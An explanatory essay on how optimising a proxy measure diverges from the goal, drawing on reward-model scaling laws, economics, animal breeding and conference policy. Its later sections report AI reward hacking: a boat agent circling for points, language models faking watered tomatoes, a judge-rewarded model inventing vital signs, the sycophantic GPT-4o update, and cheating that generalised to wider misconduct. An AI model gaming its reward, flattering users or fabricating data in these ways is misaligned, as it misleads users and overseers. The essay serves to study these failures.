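reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 would lose a quarter of that peak gain.

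The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before they failed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Bell-shaped errors that are independent of quality can't explain the decline, since a higher score would then always mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to failure at extremes. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error depends on quality, because the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. The experiment also leaves out errors by human judges, who may mark an answer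 as better when it isn't what they really want.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

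Errors too small to cause a decline can still slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad answer whose reward is above the model's current average but below the best answer's. Suppose the average is 0.2, the best answer gets 1 and the bad answer gets 0.6. Training may first move the model towards the bad answer and stall there. By the same reasoning, underrating a mediocre answer can speed up learning, because it removes a place to stall.

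### Distance penalties and early stopping

The usual precaution is to train the model to maximise its reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to show how the damage from errors depends on λ. If the proxy overrates an answer by 2 points, the answer's probability is multiplied by an extra e^(2/λ) before rescaling, which is about 7 when λ is 1 and about 3,000 when λ is 0.25.

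A distance penalty therefore limits the effect of moderate errors, especially on unusual answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model writes an answer that scores 1,000 once in 5 billion attempts. Raising its frequency to 1% adds 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.17. For an answer that scores a million and occurs once in 5 × 10¹⁸ attempts, raising the frequency to one in 100,000 also adds 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, there is always a model that has an arbitrarily high average score and is arbitrarily close to the starting model, and it may be no more useful.

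They also searched for such answers in practice. The best text they found for Starling was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about one reward model, but a search can cover only a tiny part of all possible texts.

Stopping early may work as well as a penalty. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty made training settle sooner but did not change the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

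Early stopping can help with any error that does harm only after a certain amount of optimisation, but someone has to know where to stop. Gui and colleagues used correct labels on half of the questions to choose a limit on the number of answers, and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy, compared with always choosing the best of 32, by 9 percentage points in the six combinations with bad top scores and by about 1 point on average over all 65. A softer rule, which doesn't always pick the top-scoring answer, did about as well.

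*Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts how hard to select based on the shape of the top of the score distribution, which requires no labels. This may not be enough information. Gui and colleagues did not test *Best-of-Tails*, but they found that a simple measure of the top scores' spread predicted failure poorly, because it doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are right.

### Averaging and worst-case optimisation

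Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors. If four tests each have an independent error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.25, and an applicant whose average score is +3 has an expected quality of 2.4 instead of 1.5. But if half of each test's error variance comes from a mistake that all the tests share, the expected quality is 1.8 with four tests and can't exceed 2.0 however many tests are averaged.

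Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove something similar for language models. As the number of reward models n grows, the result of training on their average approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. The limit is the ideal result only if the models' errors average out to zero. In practice, the models are likely to share errors that don't average out, because developers often build them all from the same base model.

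Another approach is to prepare for the worst reward that is consistent with what the developers know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that a reference system encounters. Many possible true rewards satisfy this condition. The method maximises the improvement under the least favourable of them, which is

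r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new system's behaviour is from the reference system's. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when r is 0.9. When r is 0.4, the formula gives −0.52, so the system should change less.

This method targets errors in situations that the reference system rarely meets, where a good correlation on ordinary behaviour helps little. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and on training a language model. Its worst-case results were better than those of a method that only penalises distance, and its true rewards were competitive. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, because the method is trained to improve worst-case results. In a more independent test, which sampled 1,000 possible true rewards for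 the traffic and pandemic tasks, the method usually had a higher average reward and less variation. In the language model task, averaging several reward models gave only a limited improvement.

The main risk is that the system becomes too cautious. If the set of possible rewards is too broad, the system guards against absurd ones and achieves little. Liu and colleagues narrowed the set by assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, but the benefit shrank when the true reward depended on features they had left out. Developers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward.

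### Envelope sampling

If a reward model overrates a rare kind of answer, developers can correct it only after finding some examples. Labelling typical answers from the starting model may not turn up any, although training will soon make them common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, published in October, propose envelope sampling to find them in advance:

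1. Train a copy of the model on the flawed judge's scores.
2. Sample answers from this copy, giving extra weight to its less likely ones.
3. Have experts label the sample.
4. Correct the judge, and use it to train the original model.

The researchers tried this on a language model that wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored notes for completeness, so it rewarded invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. They corrected the judge with eight labelled notes. During training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the starting model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Completeness rose in both cases.

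A second test used trivia questions and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user's wrong answer. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and labelling them gave no information about the judge's mistake. After 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%. In this test, the researchers calculated the effect of training instead of training a model, and they allowed only two answers to each question.

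Envelope sampling suits rare, systematic errors that an expert would recognise. Its theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. In the medical test, another language model stood in for the physicians, so the results don't show how well the method works with real expert labels.

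## Qualities the measure leaves out

Selecting on an accurate measure can still do harm if the measure leaves out something people value. A bakery's accounts may record every loaf correctly but not the noise its ovens make at four in the morning. Selection makes the missing quality worse mostly when that quality competes with the measured ones for something scarce.

### A limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the problem with a simple model:

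- The world has several features, and people value more of each.
- Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- More of any feature costs more, and the total cost can't exceed a fixed budget.
- An optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each quality. Suppose the scores start at 2 for revenue, 2 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 16, and the measure includes only revenue and engagement. If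 no score can go below zero, fully optimising the measure raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and lowers diversity and well-being to 0, so the total falls to 14.1.

Full optimisation always drives every unseen feature to its floor in this model. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the proxy score is as high as it can be, but some unseen feature is still above its floor.
2. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees some of the budget.
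3. Spending the freed budget on a feature that the proxy includes raises the score.
4. So the score was not as high as it could be, which contradicts step 1.

Step 2 fails if lowering the unseen feature frees no resources. For example, if a clean kitchen reduces waste, a bakery that maximises profit will keep its kitchen clean even if no customer sees it.

### Neth's example

Reaching the floor is not always harmful, as the philosopher Sven Neth shows with a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Value is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can go below zero, and the budget is

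2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both at 3.32, with a value of 6.64. The proxy is x alone, so maximising it drives y to 0. Because y still uses 1 unit of the budget at 0, x ends at log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which is also the value.

The table shows the path from a starting point of (3, 3) if the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it cuts y.

| x | y | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
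| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Most of the damage comes at the end, when gaining the last quarter of a unit of x lowers y by two units. From (2, 2), the same optimiser would first raise the value from 4 to 6, then lower it to 4.25. Full optimisation would therefore leave the value slightly higher than at the start, but much lower than if the optimiser had stopped earlier.

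### When full optimisation does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm, and Neth calls theirs Compactness. It requires that, for any given value, the states that fit the budget and have at least that value form a compact set, whether or not they meet the floors. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either break the budget or lower the value below the given level.

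They prove that this condition holds exactly when a low enough floor always leads to disaster. For any value, however low, fully optimising any such proxy will end at or below that value if an unseen feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, lowering the floor of y from 0 to −10 raises x only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the final value drops to −5.68.

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm with the floors that actually exist. The example satisfies Compactness, but an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) still gains value.

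The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a lower limit. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) ranks every state in the same order but keeps all values between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails because no state is worth less than 0, however far x and y fall. But an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) ends in the same state as before, which is worse than where it started.

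Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest achievable value, at least one unseen feature is above its floor. Full optimisation of the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unseen feature is above its floor now, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. Full optimisation then leaves things worse than they were.

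Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. The best state without any y is worth 4.25, which is less than 6 but more than 4.

Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since it stipulates that the floor is worse than the present. The proof about floors supplies the rest. The condition is still useful because people can often judge whether it holds by asking if they would give up all of the unseen quality for the best possible scores on everything else. But neither condition shows when the decline will begin, or whether something else will stop the optimisation first.

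One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of budget spent on it. At (4, 2), a little extra budget adds four times as much value if spent on y instead of x, so the proxy should now favour y. They prove that, under some further assumptions, repeatedly trading the least sensitive feature for the most sensitive one while holding the others fixed leads to the best state.

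Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, when people use proxies because they can't. Early stopping requires only that someone notice when things are getting worse overall, which may be hard if the damage appears slowly.

### Paying for the measured task

Economists had reached a related result by studying pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

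Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how to divide the hours between basic skills and creative thinking. If the benefit to pupils is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for test scores may persuade the teacher to work 45 hours. But every hour on creative thinking now means a smaller bonus, so the teacher spends all 45 hours on basic skills and the benefit is 45 × 0 = 0.

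Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever neglecting the unmeasured task makes the job worthless and the worker finds effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks interchangeable. This is true even if the measurement is perfect.

In less extreme cases, some bonus may be worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus per hour of measured work amounts to

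bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and d is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If B₁ is £10, B₂ is £12 and d is one half, the best bonus is £4. If B₂ is £20 instead, the best bonus is zero. If the measured task makes the other one easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than £10. Noisy measurement makes the best bonus smaller if the worker dislikes risk.

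All of this assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus. If they don't, weakening the bonus for the measured task won't get the other task done.

Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the equipment or annoys regular customers loses some of the restaurant's future value, but an employed manager doesn't, so giving the manager a large bonus for this year's sales would be riskier for the company. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because more ambitious managers may choose to become franchisees.

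Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks into jobs by how easily they can be measured. One worker could do the easily measured tasks for a large bonus, while another does the rest for a salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and teaching someone to write may not be separable from teaching them to think.

### What prices leave out

Selection by profit ignores any cost or benefit that doesn't affect a firm's accounts. Economists call these effects externalities, and pollution is the standard example. Suppose one dye works cleans its waste water and makes a barrel of dye for £90. Its rival dumps the waste in a river and makes a barrel for £80, but each barrel does £25 of damage to a fishery downstream. If a barrel sells for £85, the clean works loses money and closes, although the rival's dye costs society £105 a barrel.

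The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such damage. A tax of £25 a barrel would raise the rival's cost to £105, and the market would then favour the clean works, but someone has to estimate the damage to set the tax. Ronald Coase later argued that the parties could sometimes solve the problem themselves. For instance, if the rival could clean its waste for an extra £10 a barrel, the fishery would gain by paying it £15 a barrel to do so. Such deals are much harder to arrange when the pollution slightly harms a million people.

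Prices can also leave out a quality that buyers care about but can't see. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of bad used cars, or "lemons", to show how this can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between £0 and £2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owners know how good their cars are.

At a price of £1,000, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than £1,000 to them. These are worth an average of £500 to the owners and £750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay £1,000. If the price drops to £750, owners withdraw the best of these cars, and the rest are worth an average of £563 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers, on average, than the price. No cars sell, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

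The result depends on how much quality varies. If the cars were worth between £1,000 and £2,000 to their owners, all of them could sell for £2,000, because the average car would be worth £2,250 to a buyer. Guarantees and independent inspections also help because they make the price depend on quality again.

### Hens selected by cage

A hen's effect on her neighbours is an externality too. Hens that share a cage may peck and even kill one another. A hen may lay more eggs because she bullies the others away from the food, so a breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs may be selecting bullies.

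Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, calculate the total effect of a hen's genes in a cage of n birds as

total effect = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

Suppose a gene lets a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but makes each cage-mate lay 2 fewer. In a cage of nine, the total effect of one hen carrying the gene is 10 − 8 × 2 = −6 eggs a year. Individual selection favours the gene, although the gene lowers the output of the flock.

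When unrelated hens share a cage, selecting the best individual layers raises average output only if V + (n − 1)K is positive. Here n is the number of hens in the cage, V is the variance of hens' genetic effects on their own output, and K is the covariance between those effects and hens' genetic effects on the output of each cage-mate. If V is 100 and K is −20, the sum for nine hens is −60, so selecting the best layers lowers average output. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers selected quail for body weight in groups of 16 unrelated birds, and weight declined slightly.

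In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead selected whole cages of hens. Each cage held the offspring of one male, and Muir kept or rejected each cage's hens as a group. The table shows the changes between the second and sixth generations.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
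| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival doubled, while daily laying rose by about 30%. By the sixth generation, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone. But no unselected hens lived in shared cages for comparison, so changes in conditions from year to year may account for some of the improvement.

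*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that commercial selection for egg production significantly raised the output of Dekalb XL hens over more than 20 years, but also increased deaths from pecking and related injuries about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

Selecting by cage works like Pigou's tax, since a bully's score now includes the harm she does to her cage-mates. Nobody has to watch the hens or estimate that harm. But Ellen and colleagues point out that group selection is efficient only if the animals in a group are closely enough related, and that choosing whole families increases inbreeding. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* suggests applying the same principle to scientists by evaluating groups instead of individuals.

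### Dairy cattle and fertility

For decades, American dairy breeders selected mainly for milk, and the cows became less fertile. The average annual yield of Holsteins rose from 6,309 kilograms in 1964 to 11,324 in 2004, while the time a cow took to conceive grew by about 30 days (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019, *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*).

An experiment at the University of Minnesota makes it unlikely that more intensive farming caused the decline in fertility. Since 1964, the university has kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same conditions as a line selected for milk. Yield and fertility hardly changed in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both.

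In the parts of the genome that selection had changed, Ma and colleagues also identified 198 genes known to affect fertility. Around these genes, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower fertility than such variants were across the whole genome.

Even a weak genetic link between yield and fertility can do damage over 40 years. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between protein yield and the daughter pregnancy rate, which is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. The rate's heritability is about 0.04, so one cow's record is weak evidence about her genes. Breeders have to average the records of many daughters to estimate a bull's effect on fertility.

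The US Department of Agriculture publishes an index that ranks dairy animals by their genes. The index included milk yield from 1971 but did not include fertility until 2003 (VanRaden, 2004, *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*). Daughter pregnancy rate then received 7% of the total weight (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). The index added separate conception rates for cows and heifers in 2014 (Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, *Lifetime Merit Indexes*).

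In the current index (USDA, 2025), the three fertility measures have a combined weight of 4.4%, compared with 31.8% for milk fat. USDA expects selection on the index to raise both conception rates by about 2 percentage points per decade and lower the daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 points. So including fertility should roughly stop the decline, but a measure in the index can still get slightly worse if others have much more weight.

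This balance may be right for farmers' profits, but USDA counts only a trait's direct benefits to the herd's profit, even when the trait may also benefit consumers. Better health therefore raises a cow's score only as far as it saves or earns the farmer money, and the index doesn't count her suffering separately.

Fertility was more stable in Norway, where breeders had long included it in their index. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that several measures of fertility stayed fairly constant in Norwegian Red cattle between 1985 and 2005, while fertility fell in dairy cattle worldwide. Because Norwegian Reds are a different breed on different farms, this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the Minnesota experiment.

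Fertility in American Holsteins fell a long way, but not as far as it could have, partly because milk production depends on it. A cow starts to give milk only after she has calved, so selection for milk also removes cows that can't conceive at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, milk and fertility compete over part of their range, but a cow needs some minimum fertility to give any milk.

### Code and mathematics

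Recent work with AI provides two more examples of a measured quantity growing faster than the thing people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

At the upper estimate, a release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. A firm that judged its AI tools by activity would greatly overestimate their value. But the study doesn't show that rewarding activity caused the gap. Writing code may have become faster while testing it and deciding what to build did not, and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases.

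In the same month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for understanding mathematics because people could rarely do it without learning something new about the subject. An AI system can now produce a proof that a computer confirms before any person understands it. Mathematicians may still learn a lot from such a proof later, so solving a problem this way doesn't necessarily reduce understanding. But understanding could decline if mathematicians spent less time explaining ideas and training students because solving problems brought more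 money and prestige. By Neth's stronger condition, pursuing solutions would eventually do harm if solving every famous problem while losing almost all human understanding would leave mathematics worse than it is today.

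## When the selected can influence their own score

The colonial government of Hanoi began paying for dead rats in the spring of 1902 because it feared bubonic plague. John and colleagues describe how the scheme went wrong:

1. Officials paid rat catchers for each dead rat. Over the next few months the catchers delivered more and more, but there seemed to be as many live rats underground as before.
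2. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so officials began paying for tails instead.
3. They also opened the scheme to all residents, at one cent a tail, and thousands of tails came in.
4. People noticed live rats without tails running through the city. Residents may have let them go so that they would breed.
5. Some residents started rat farms.
6. When the government ended the bounty, the farmers released their worthless rats and the rat population surged.

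Once officials switched to paying for tails, a payment no longer meant that a rat had died, only that somebody had caught one. Residents earned one cent for a female rat's tail whether they killed her or let her go, but if they let her go and five of her young survived, they could collect five more cents. The bounty therefore rewarded people more for keeping rats alive than for killing them. This failure was adversarial, but similar failures happen without an adversary.

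### Pressure without intention

John and colleagues claim that a system pursuing a goal will typically use a proxy for it, and that rewarding or selecting on the proxy creates pressure for the two to diverge. They argue that the proxy and the goal will diverge unless something else in the system counteracts this pressure.

There is usually more than one way to raise a score, and some ways skip the work that the goal requires. These shortcuts tend to raise the score more for the same effort, so selection favours those who take them, whether or not they realise they are skipping the work.

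Suppose 99% of Hanoi's tail collectors are trappers who each kill 10 wild rats a week, and 1% are breeders who each farm 20. Nobody changes methods, but collectors stay in the trade, or attract newcomers to their method, in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of breeders to trappers then doubles every round.

| Round | Breeders | Tails per collector | Wild rats killed per collector |
|---|---|---|---|
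| 0 | 1% | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 14% | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 56% | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 19.1 | 0.9 |

An official who saw only the number of tails would think that the scheme was improving every round.

John and colleagues argue that a measure can be gamed or hacked without anyone planning it. One of their examples is pregnancy in primates and horses, where the mother's body uses a chemical signal from the embryo to judge the embryo's quality. An embryo has no intentions, but a gene that makes embryos produce more of the signal can spread even if it doesn't make them healthier.

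The last part of the claim is hard to test. If a proxy works well for fifty years, defenders of the theory can always say that something must have been holding the pressure back. To make predictions with the theory, they have to specify in advance what would hold it back.

One commentary on the paper offers the simple rules of thumb people use to make decisions as a test case. These rules also rely on proxies, but feedback doesn't make them fail. The commentary suggests that a successful rule works because the two sides have the same goal.

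A bird that picks berries by their colour is using a proxy for sugar, and its choices affect which plants reproduce. But a plant gains when birds eat its fruit after the seeds have matured, so a colour that shows ripeness accurately benefits both. Some orchids, by contrast, look like flowers full of nectar but contain none, because they benefit from an insect's visit even when it finds no food.

Other rules of thumb are safe for a simpler reason. Someone who takes an umbrella when the clouds are dark is also using a proxy, but clouds gain nothing from looking dark. John and colleagues can easily accept this case because it involves no reward or selection. The fruit case is harder for them to accommodate because selection does act on the fruit's colour. It suggests a narrower claim, that the pressure arises only when some way of raising the score without serving the goal brings more benefit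 than serving it. A safe rule of thumb can also become unsafe, as when shoppers who pick the reddest tomatoes give growers a reason to favour redness over taste.

### Costly signals

A proxy can also survive when the two sides have different goals, if poor performers would have to pay more than good ones to fake it. Michael Spence worked this out for education and hiring in 1973, and Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals two years later. On Zahavi's account, a peacock's tail can show his condition because a weak bird would suffer more from carrying it. (The next section covers another explanation of the tail, runaway sexual selection.)

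Suppose a hotel wants skilled bakers, and getting the job is worth 60 hours of work to any applicant. The hotel asks each applicant to bake a certain number of perfect batches of croissants. A skilled baker needs one hour per perfect batch, while an unskilled baker needs three because most attempts fail.

A skilled baker will apply if the hotel asks for fewer than 60 batches. An unskilled baker, who needs three hours per batch, will apply only if it asks for fewer than 20, because 20 batches would take 60 hours. Any requirement between 20 and 60 therefore separates the two.

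| Hours per batch, skilled | Hours per batch, unskilled | Requirements that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 to 60 batches |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 200 to 600 batches |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

The second row could describe a better oven that makes everyone ten times as fast. The test still works if the hotel asks for ten times as many croissants. In the third row, anyone can buy frozen croissants that look home-made, so the test stops working no matter how many the hotel asks for.

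So a signal can stay reliable after it becomes easy to send, as long as it remains much harder for poor performers to send than for good ones. It can be easy for good performers because its reliability depends on how hard it would be for poor performers to send.

### Cheap papers

Writing a research paper used to be a signal of understanding because, like solving a famous problem, it was hard to do without that understanding. A conference that selected good papers therefore also selected speakers who could explain them.

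The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made papers much easier to produce. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. AI presumably helps experts too, but it helps non-experts more because they could not have written the paper without it.

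Conference submissions have grown quickly. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Its committee then expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits, and its public list has 1,665 even with the limits. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, received 50% and 66% more submissions for 2027 than for 2026, while submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. We can't tell from these figures how many of the authors don't understand their papers, because experts who now write three papers a year instead of one would also raise the total.

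Several of the new rules, which STOC's call for papers sets out, make a weak submission more costly:

- Nobody may appear on more than five submissions, so an author with many papers has to choose among them.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. A bad paper can therefore harm a reputation, though this deters newcomers less than established researchers.
- Authors must send a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work and what is new about it.

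The video is the best signal of the three. Someone who understands a proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must first study the proof, and that study produces the understanding the committee wants. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The rule has weaknesses, though. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, and a person could read out a script they only half understand. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but 1,665 interviews would take a lot of reviewers' time. The committee calls its rules experiments, and the conference in June 2027 will provide better evidence of whether speakers can answer questions about their work.

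### Reward hacking

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares scientists who publish large numbers of poor papers with AI models that learn to satisfy the letter of their training but not its spirit. The best-known early case is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

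The boat agent had no information that anyone wanted it to race. Training reinforced whatever had led to points, as in the example of the breeders.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models small grid puzzles with two scores. The observed reward is the proxy, and a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4, apparently by making the tomatoes look watered.

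Part of such a gap may come from confusion, because the prompts didn't describe the task. The researchers checked this on a boat-race puzzle. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A related model with more capacity for step-by-step reasoning scored 48 without that instruction. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause, but in this test the instruction closed about half of the gap between the two models.

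Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models directly on the observed reward. Training reliably raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned reward, so they converged on it before trying the better one.

When people provide the reward, a model can raise its score by pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well on standard tests, and a small group of users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly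 off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery then and gave more weight to the test and trial results.

For tasks with no single right answer, developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, checks one by one. A rubric spreads the score over several qualities, so flattery alone raises it less. But each criterion is itself a proxy for quality. If a rubric for medical advice gives a point for mentioning side effects, an answer that lists forty gets the point, but may help the patient less than one that names the two that matter. The invented blood pressures in the medical notes described earlier were a response to a judge that scored completeness.

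The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes rubric grading among the settings where a model can learn to exploit its judge. It attributes reward hacking to the way every score compresses many qualities into a few numbers, so that a valid proof and a made-up argument may receive the same mark. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Retraining the judge may not help, because judge and model can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

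### What spreads from learned hacking

If a model cheats on only one type of programming task, the cheating is a nuisance. It would matter much more if learning to cheat changed the model's behaviour in other situations. Anthropic investigated this possibility in a study published in November 2025.

The researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Soon after the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misconduct increased on all six separate evaluations. Training on the documents alone had not caused this increase. Misconduct also did not increase in a comparison run that used the same tasks but penalized cheating.

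The comparison run makes it likely that successful cheating caused the change, rather than programming practice in general. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* also supports this conclusion. It reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated more when doing so would cause serious harm, though it warns that the models may have recognised the situations as tests.

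What the model learns seems to depend partly on how developers describe the task. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so taking it is no longer disobedient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial solution that can still have undesirable effects.

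### Attention to the grader

A model can also score well for a reason unrelated to what the score is meant to measure. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, the hidden score measured whether a model would accept interruption. One model scored almost perfectly because it treated the interruption square as an object to collect.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a more important ambiguity. A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects a reward from the grader, the process that scores its answers. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

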